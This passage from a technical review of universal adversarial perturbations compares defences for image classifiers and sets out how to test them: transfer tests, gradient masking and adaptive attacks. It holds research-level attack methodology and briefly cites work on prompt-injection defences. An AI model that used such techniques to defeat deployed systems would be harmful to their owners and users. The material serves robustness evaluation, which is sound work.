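Mummadi and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, vegetation and so on. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The attacker tries to make the network output the labels of one particular scene whatever the image shows, and succeeds if 95% of pixels get the chosen label.

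The comparison uses one ordinary and one shared form of adversarial training that performed almost equally well on clean images, slightly below the undefended network. The table gives the smallest perturbation budget with which an attack was found to succeed in each case.

| Training | Image-specific, chosen scene | Universal, chosen scene | Universal, any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
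| Adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared, groups of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Shared adversarial training nearly doubled the budget needed for a universal perturbation compared with ordinary adversarial training, but nearly halved the budget needed for an image-specific one. This is consistent with the risk inequality, since image-specific attacks still need the smaller budget in every row of the table.

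Mummadi and colleagues attribute the split to what each kind of perturbation can do. An attacker who sees the image can add structure from the target scene and weaken structure already there, for instance by blurring the edge of a windowsill. A universal pattern isn't fitted to the edges in any one image, so it can't erase them and has to add stronger structure of its own. A pattern shared by several images has nearly the same limitation. A network trained on shared perturbations therefore learns mainly to ignore added structure, and is left more exposed to perturbations that erase existing structure.

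The evidence for this mechanism is a comparison of pictures, and the universal attacks were tested on only 16 images. The two networks also had different training budgets, 8 for ordinary adversarial training and 30 for the shared version. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a defence at a given clean performance, but because the budgets differ, sharing alone may not explain the whole difference.

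### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues go further and keep a single perturbation for the whole of training. They solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i+v,y_i)$$

by alternating two updates. For each batch, the developer first adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Then the developer moves the pattern by a full ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it. The pattern carries over from batch to batch, so the developer never recomputes it from scratch.

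This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, because the weights and the pattern each need a separate gradient computation. Training against perturbations made with seven gradient steps per image takes about four times as much computation as this method. A more efficient version gets both gradients from the same computation and updates the weights and pattern simultaneously, which adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

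Carrying the pattern over is also the method's most doubtful feature. Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a pattern that changes by one step per batch can keep up with changes in the network's weights. If it lagged behind, the network would learn to resist only that pattern and remain vulnerable to others. A fresh attack on the finished network can test for this, and Shafahi and colleagues ran one. The table gives accuracy under that attack at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 on ImageNet, the same budgets as in training.

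| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | AlexNet on ImageNet, clean | AlexNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, alternating updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, simultaneous updates | 93.5% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the alternating version lost less than two points of accuracy to a new pattern, and even less to the older 2017 attack. Its clean accuracy was also six points higher than that of the network trained against seven-step attacks on each image. On ImageNet the protection is less complete, and the lower-compute version's accuracy falls 20 points under attack. A universally trained ResNet-101 reached 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary version, though Shafahi and colleagues give no clean accuracy alongside that figure.

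How well a network resists universal perturbations depends partly on how the developer updates the pattern during training. Plain gradient steps left networks relatively vulnerable because the pattern never became strong enough to train them well. Networks trained with sign steps and Adam kept 91.8% and 91.6% accuracy, respectively, under universal attack, but only 17.2% and 2.6% against image-specific perturbations, which require the attacker to see the image in advance.

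Benz and colleagues (2021) extended the method by using a separate perturbation for each class, after observing that universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, list a clean accuracy of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 for the class-wise version, compared with 94.3% for the original. They don't report how well it resists newly computed perturbations, so it's unclear from their comparison whether the class-wise version is more robust.

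### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues wanted to repair an existing network without computing any universal perturbations. They start from the idea that a universal pattern supplies a few dominant features that outweigh the image. To measure dominance, they convert the activations of a layer into probabilities p_k that sum to 1 and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

For four neurons, the entropy H of their shares of activity is 1.39 if all are equally active and 0.17 if one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each. In a late layer of a ResNet50, the entropy averaged 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for images with a universal perturbation. Early layers showed little difference.

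*Democratic Training* repairs a network using at most 5% of the training images. For each image, the developer searches within the perturbation budget for a change that lowers the entropy of a late layer, then trains the network to label both the clean and the changed image correctly. The method is named for the many features the network must learn to rely on.

The main results are for attacks aimed at a chosen class at ε = 10. Across seven networks, repair reduced the average share of images assigned to that class from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. But the perturbations were trained on the networks before repair. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues repeated the attack on six of the repaired networks.

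| Network and data | Old pattern, before repair | Old pattern, after repair | New pattern, after repair | Accuracy under the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 49.1% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% | 38.5% |
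| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 55.9% |

New patterns trained after the repair moved 23.6% of images into the chosen class on average, compared with 2.8% for the old patterns. The lower figure is mostly due to how poorly old patterns transfer to changed weights. The repair still helps a good deal, since the attack succeeded on 77% of images before it.

The share of images pushed into the chosen class also understates the damage. The repaired MobileNet labels about 97% of clean images correctly. The new pattern pushed 17.4% of images into the chosen class but lowered accuracy by more than 30 points, so many images ended up in other wrong classes. An attacker who accepts any error would probably do better. Sun and colleagues also tested such attacks, and the fooling ratio fell from 90.7% to 30.0% on average and to 55.9% on VGG19. However, these patterns again appear to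 come from the unrepaired networks.

They also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and keeps the entropy high while computing the pattern. On ResNet50, this attack succeeded on at most 0.1% of images after repair, but it seems to have been computed on the original network. The simple attack, computed on the repaired network, succeeded on 11.5%. Access to the new weights helped the attacker much more than knowledge of the method, and the obvious next test is an attack that uses both.

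TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, kept accuracy under attack at 81.6% on average, compared with about 69% for *Democratic Training*, but reduced clean accuracy by 11 points. *Democratic Training* needs less computation, which suits someone who can't retrain a network fully. Its repair took between 7 and 36 minutes per network.

### How a certificate against universal perturbations works

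A certificate proves that no pattern within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage, rather than searching for a damaging one. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such certificate for universal perturbations. Earlier certificates treated each image separately. By the risk inequality, they remain valid for universal perturbations, but they are needlessly pessimistic.

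The method looks at margins. The margin of image i against class j is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for j, and the network is right if every margin is positive. Replacing each nonlinear step of the network with straight-line bounds gives, for each margin, a formula that holds for every pattern v within the budget:

$$m_{i,j}(v)\ \ge\ a_{i,j}\cdot v+b_{i,j}$$

An optimisation program then looks for the single v that minimises the number of images whose bounds are all above zero. The network is guaranteed to classify at least that many images in the batch correctly.

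A certificate can guarantee more when it takes into account that all images share the same v. For example, suppose v is a single number between −10 and 10, the first image's margin is at least 5 + v, and the second's is at least 5 − v. Taken separately, each bound can fall to −5, so an image-by-image certificate guarantees nothing. But no single v makes both bounds negative, so the universal certificate guarantees that at least one of the two images is classified correctly.

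The program's size depends on the number of images and classes and not on the size of the network, which keeps it manageable for small batches. Zeng and colleagues also extend the guarantee from the batch to the population the images came from. With probability 1 − ξ over the choice of n random images, accuracy under any pattern in the budget is at least the certified accuracy minus t, where

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac4n\ln\frac1\xi.$$

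For 95% confidence, t is about 13 percentage points with 100 images and 4 with 1,000.

Certifying a whole test set at once takes too much computation, so Xu and Singh certify groups of five images and average the results. This still gives a valid guarantee for the whole test set, because no single pattern can cause more errors in a group than that group's own worst pattern. The average is pessimistic for the same reason that small groups give a loose bound in shared adversarial training.

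### Training for a certificate

Xu and Singh also developed CITRUS, a training method meant to raise the certificate. It is based on the observation that a universal perturbation matters only if it harms at least two images. For each image in a batch of five, the developer adds the perturbations computed for the other four, then draws a small box of possible inputs around each result and passes it through the network as a set of intervals, one for each neuron. Training lowers the worst loss that those intervals allow.

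Leaving out the image's own perturbation was important. When Xu and Singh included it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, certified accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%.

The next table compares CITRUS with the best result among three earlier methods, which train for image-specific certificates. "Best" means the highest certified accuracy.

| Data and budget | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best earlier method, clean | Best earlier method, certified |
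|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

Clean accuracy improves the most, while certified accuracy hardly changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CITRUS reached a certified accuracy of 95.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so high certified accuracy is possible when the task is easy enough.

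The contrast with universal adversarial training is much larger. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, Xu and Singh could certify only 0.9% accuracy for a universally trained network, 1.5% for the class-wise version and 0.0% for a network trained against image-specific perturbations. Yet when Shafahi and colleagues ran fresh attacks on a universally trained network with the same clean accuracy (94.3%), it still reached 91.6%. If the two are the same network, its true worst-case accuracy lies between 0.9% and 91.6%.

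The range is this wide because attacks can miss the worst pattern and the verifier's bounds are very loose on networks that weren't trained to keep them tight. A certificate near zero therefore isn't evidence that a damaging pattern exists. The CITRUS network has a guarantee of 39.9%, but its accuracy on clean images is about 31 points lower than the universally trained network's. Some of that loss may be due to its smaller architecture.

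Certification is also slow. Training CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 took nearly 20 hours on one graphics card, and verifying the test set took another 11. Training SABR, an earlier method, took about 4 hours. On TinyImageNet, where images are far smaller than ordinary photographs, CITRUS's perturbation budget is ε = 1, a tenth of what most universal attacks on ImageNet use.

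## What does a transfer test show about a defence?

A successful transfer attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed one is little evidence that the defence works. The tester may have tried the wrong pattern, or the target may be hard to fool for reasons unrelated to the defence. A few extra measurements can distinguish these explanations, and the most informative is a new attack on the defended model itself.

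### One pattern gives a lower bound

Universal risk is a maximum over all the patterns within the budget. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the average loss under a pattern v is the error rate, err(v). For any tested patterns v₁ to v_K in S,

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta,S)=\sup_{v\in S}\mathrm{err}(v)\ \ge\ \max_{k\le K}\mathrm{err}(v_k),$$

because the maximum over a whole set cannot be smaller than the maximum over a few of its members. Testing more patterns can raise the bound but never lower it, and no number of failed patterns gives an upper limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry for attacks in general: an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

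The bound applies equally whether the pattern was computed on the target, computed on another network, or drawn at random.

The bound applies to the whole population of images, but a test uses a sample. With 5,000 images, an error rate of 57.5% has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. If a tester tries many patterns and measures the best one on the same images used to choose it, its success rate will look slightly too high. Measuring it on a separate set of images avoids this.

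### Three attacks on the same network

Li and colleagues compared nine defences, including an Inception-v3 ensemble-trained with three networks, which had 25.0% clean error. The table lists three universal attacks on this defended model, all computed at ε = 16 on the same undefended Inception-v3. The last column gives the conclusion a tester might have drawn from each attack alone.

| Attack | Error increase | Error under attack | Accuracy lost, as a share of clean accuracy | Likely conclusion |
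|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 1.00 | 26.0% | 1% | The defence stops universal patterns |
| Generative attack | 5.48 | 30.5% | 7% | The defence has a minor weakness |
| Striped pattern | 32.5 | 57.5% | 43% | The defence fails on a large share of images |

The three error rates are consistent, since each is a valid lower bound on the same universal risk. The two lower rates, 26.0% and 30.5%, underestimate that risk. Even 57.5% may be too low, because the comparison includes no universal attack computed on the defended network itself.

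Rankings of defences have the same problem, since this network ranks below the PGD-trained one when tested with the striped pattern but above it when tested with the two older attacks.

Even with a fixed pass mark, the verdict on a defence can depend on the perturbation budget. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models try to break published image defences, suggests counting the defences whose accuracy under attack falls below half their clean accuracy. For this network, the threshold would be 37.5%. The striped pattern left accuracy above that threshold at ε = 16 (42.5%) and below it at ε = 32 (14.2%).

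### Low transfer without a defence

Lee and colleagues measured a fooling ratio of 13.9% on DeiT3, an undefended transformer, using a pattern from ConvNeXt-B. They measured a similar ratio, 13.1%, on an Inception-ResNet-v2 defended by ensemble training.

The pattern computed on DeiT3 did even worse against DeiT3 itself, at 9.5%, although it averaged 43% on five ordinary convolutional networks. Access to the target therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The low figures could mean that the method is unsuited to transformers, that DeiT3 is robust, or both.

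Transformers aren't always hard to fool. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, measured how much of their clean accuracy various networks lose under a range of universal attacks. Most of the networks were trained with self-supervised methods, which use images without labels. A transformer trained with one such method, MoCo v3, lost 64% of its clean accuracy.

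Among the convolutional networks, MoCo v3 lost 36% to 38%, an ordinary supervised network lost 50% and the older MoCo v1 lost 77%. None of these networks had adversarial training, yet the largest loss was about twice the smallest. Someone who added a defence to a MoCo v3 network and compared it with a supervised one would credit the defence with resistance the network already had.

A network can resist patterns transferred from other models and still be vulnerable to white-box attack, as shape-biased networks show. Developers can make a network rely on shape by training it on photographs whose textures an algorithm has replaced. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) compares four ResNet50 networks trained on different mixtures of ordinary and altered photographs. The network trained only on altered photographs was the most resistant to patterns from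 the other three. But at ε = 10, a pattern computed on that network itself cut its accuracy from 60.2% to 7.7%, almost the same level as the ordinary network, which fell from 76.1% to 7.5%. Training on altered photographs had changed which patterns worked without making the network much harder to fool.

The same paper proposes averaging the predictions of three of these networks. The combination kept 20.4% accuracy under the worst pattern tested, compared with at most 8.3% for any single network. However, the tested patterns came from individual networks, so the result is white-box for each single network but a transfer result for the combination. A pattern computed on all three together might reduce the combination's accuracy further.

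In other cases, quite different undefended models share a weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language driving systems with adversarial patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Transfer rates, which measure a patch's success on another model relative to its success on the model it was made for, were 73% to 91%. These rates show that a difference in architecture doesn't reliably block transfer, but they can't serve as a baseline for bounded perturbations, because visible patches aren't comparable with faint patterns that cover the whole image.

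A compressed copy of a network, with fewer or less precise weights, would be another useful control. Compression changes the weights for reasons unrelated to attacks, so any drop in transfer to the copy would show how much changing the weights can reduce transfer without a defence.

### Gradient masking

A model can resist gradient attacks without being robust if damaging perturbations exist but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. This is called gradient masking.

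Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a value almost never affects the result, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack never moves the pattern from its starting point. But a shift of 16 pushes about half of the values to the next multiple. An attacker can compute a pattern on the unfiltered network without needing the filter's gradient, and that pattern can therefore get through the filter.

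Athalye and colleagues describe two other causes. Random steps make any single gradient unreliable, and very long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' own white-box attack, at a perturbation budget of about 8. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used those perturbations too, so the transfer test showed that the white-box attack had missed them.

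Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%. The transfer test showed that 80% was too high, but it revealed only 13 points of the 50-point drop from 80% to 30%. All these perturbations were image-specific, though the same reasoning applies to universal ones.

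A transferred attack that beats a white-box attack is thus a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues list four more:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- Random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success.
- An attack with no size limit doesn't fool the model every time.

The signs need careful interpretation when the attack is a universal pattern. With no size limit, adding 255 to every pixel value turns every image white, so the network gives them all the same label. With 1,000 equally common classes, accuracy then drops to 0.1%, and an unlimited universal attack that leaves accuracy well above that isn't working properly. DeiT3 also shows the sign involving transfer, because the pattern made on ConvNeXt-B worked better against it than the pattern made on DeiT3 itself. DeiT3 has no defence, so it is more likely that the white-box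 attack is poorly suited to it.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give an example of this among defences that add random noise inside the network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and points out that the right attack may still be undiscovered. Attacks that need no gradients are a further check. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used them in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* to reduce the accuracy of several defences to near zero.

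### Adaptive evaluation

The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer later changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

Random resizing and padding largely resisted transferred attacks but failed against one designed for it. At ε = 16, the two older universal attacks each raised its error by less than 4 points, and no image-specific attack from the same source raised it by more than 12.0. Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 behind the same defence by averaging the gradient over many random resizings, and reduced its accuracy to 0% with half the perturbation budget. They also reached 0% against the strongest of a group of input filters that included total variation minimisation.

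The two studies may have used different classifiers behind the resizing filter. The adaptive attacks were also image-specific, so they show that adversarial risk is close to its maximum but not how high universal risk is. Their success still means that the low transfer figures are not evidence that the filter is secure in general.

Much of the usual advice comes from a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). It asks testers to state what the attacker knows, report clean accuracy, try several kinds of attack and check that each attack has converged. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which works through the checklist, also plots attack success against the perturbation budget and checks that adaptive attacks beat all others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that the checklist's items are neither necessary nor sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to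 Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) illustrates why by building stronger attacks against published defences that already had robustness evaluations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), all thirteen defences in that study were broken.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it at several budgets and attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each image, so it measures adversarial risk and can't replace a universal attack.

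Recent papers continue to emphasise adapting attacks to the defence, including for language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive attacks as a useful baseline that can overestimate security. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a new defence against existing attacks and making a best effort to adapt them to it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests an image defence with two adaptive attacks and reports the more damaging one as its main result.

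Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image. This common recommendation needs changing for universal perturbations, because it can give an error rate that no single pattern causes. If three patterns each fool a different 30% of images, it gives 90%, which bounds adversarial risk. To measure universal risk, the tester should average over the images for each pattern and then pick the worst pattern, which gives 30%.

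### A minimum test

Six measurements would make a transfer result much easier to interpret.

| Measurement | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same attack on an undefended twin of the target | The target was already hard to fool |
| Patterns from several different sources | One source happened to suit the target badly |
| Random patterns of equal size | Any disturbance would have changed as many labels |
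| At least two budgets | The defence only looks strong at one perturbation size |
| Several random seeds | One lucky or unlucky run produced the result |
| A fresh attack on the defended model | The model only resists patterns made elsewhere |

Suppose a pattern raises a hardened transformer's error by 5 points. If it raises the undefended twin's error by 8 points, the defence accounts for only 3 points of protection against that pattern. If it raises the twin's error by 60 points, the defence accounts for 55.

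The twin should share the target's architecture, training data and pretrained weights. Çağatan and colleagues found that networks largely kept their ranking in vulnerability to universal attacks after fine-tuning for new tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with only 0.12 for image-specific attacks. Training data also matter. In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy caution against direct comparisons with DINOv2, partly because its training set had over 140 million images, compared with 1.28 million for most of the other models.

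Testing a defence with patterns made on three near-identical networks is about as informative as testing it with patterns from one. In the shape-bias study, the ordinary ResNet50 and a version fine-tuned back on ordinary photographs produced patterns with almost the same effect on every target. A better set of source networks would include a convolutional network, a transformer and a defended network.

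A transfer test should include both random stripes and independent noise at each pixel, at the full perturbation budget. Noise alone isn't enough, because random stripes can do more damage to an ensemble-trained network than some optimised patterns.

A transfer test should include a perturbation budget equal to the one used in training and a larger one. Testing the striped pattern on the PGD-trained network only at ε = 16 would have missed most of the damage the pattern does at ε = 32. If the attack's success doesn't rise with the budget, the attack itself is probably faulty.

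The tester should repeat the whole attack with different random seeds and report both the average result and the worst one for the defence. The average shows what an attacker can expect from one attempt, and the worst result gives the best lower bound on universal risk. The repeated runs need to include the defended model, because its results may not vary between seeds as much or as little as those of ordinary networks.

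The tester should run a fresh attack by computing new patterns on the finished model, including any filter or detector. At least one run should start from the strongest transferred pattern and keep the best pattern found along the way. The kept pattern then can't do worse than the transferred one on the images used for the search. An attack that doesn't use gradients is a useful second check.

The transfer test and the fresh attack are most informative together. Here the fresh attack starts from scratch.

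| Transferred patterns | Fresh attack | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| succeed | succeeds | The defence is weak even against attackers without access |
| fail | succeeds | The defence may help while attackers lack access |
| succeed | fails | The weakness is real and the fresh attack missed it, perhaps because of masking |
| fail | fail | The tester has found no weakness, which is only as reassuring as the attacks were strong |

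### The case for transfer tests

Many real attackers can't run computations on the model they target, so the transfer rate directly measures the threat they pose. In the scenario studied by Fernandez and colleagues, someone who puts a patch on a bus shelter doesn't know which model a passing car uses, and manufacturers rarely disclose it. A white-box test would exaggerate what this attacker can do.

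*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against black-box attackers of varying strength, to find out whether defences that fail against attackers with full access might still work against weaker ones. If so, they could still be worth using on a system whose model stays private.

Some defences claim only black-box security, and a transfer test is the right way to judge that claim. Athalye and colleagues left ensemble adversarial training out of their case study because its developers made only this claim. The 32.5-point increase from the striped pattern is strong evidence against it at ε = 16.

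A transfer rate measures the threat only if the tested attacks are as good as those a real attacker would use. Stripes require no access to the target, so a tester who reports only the 1.00-point increase from the 2017 method understates even the black-box threat. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

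Secrecy also protects a model less against universal patterns, because one person with access can compute a pattern and share it with people who lack access. A low transfer rate therefore matters most when the model stays secret and its owner can replace it if a pattern leaks. If the weights are public, any attacker can compute a new pattern directly against the model.
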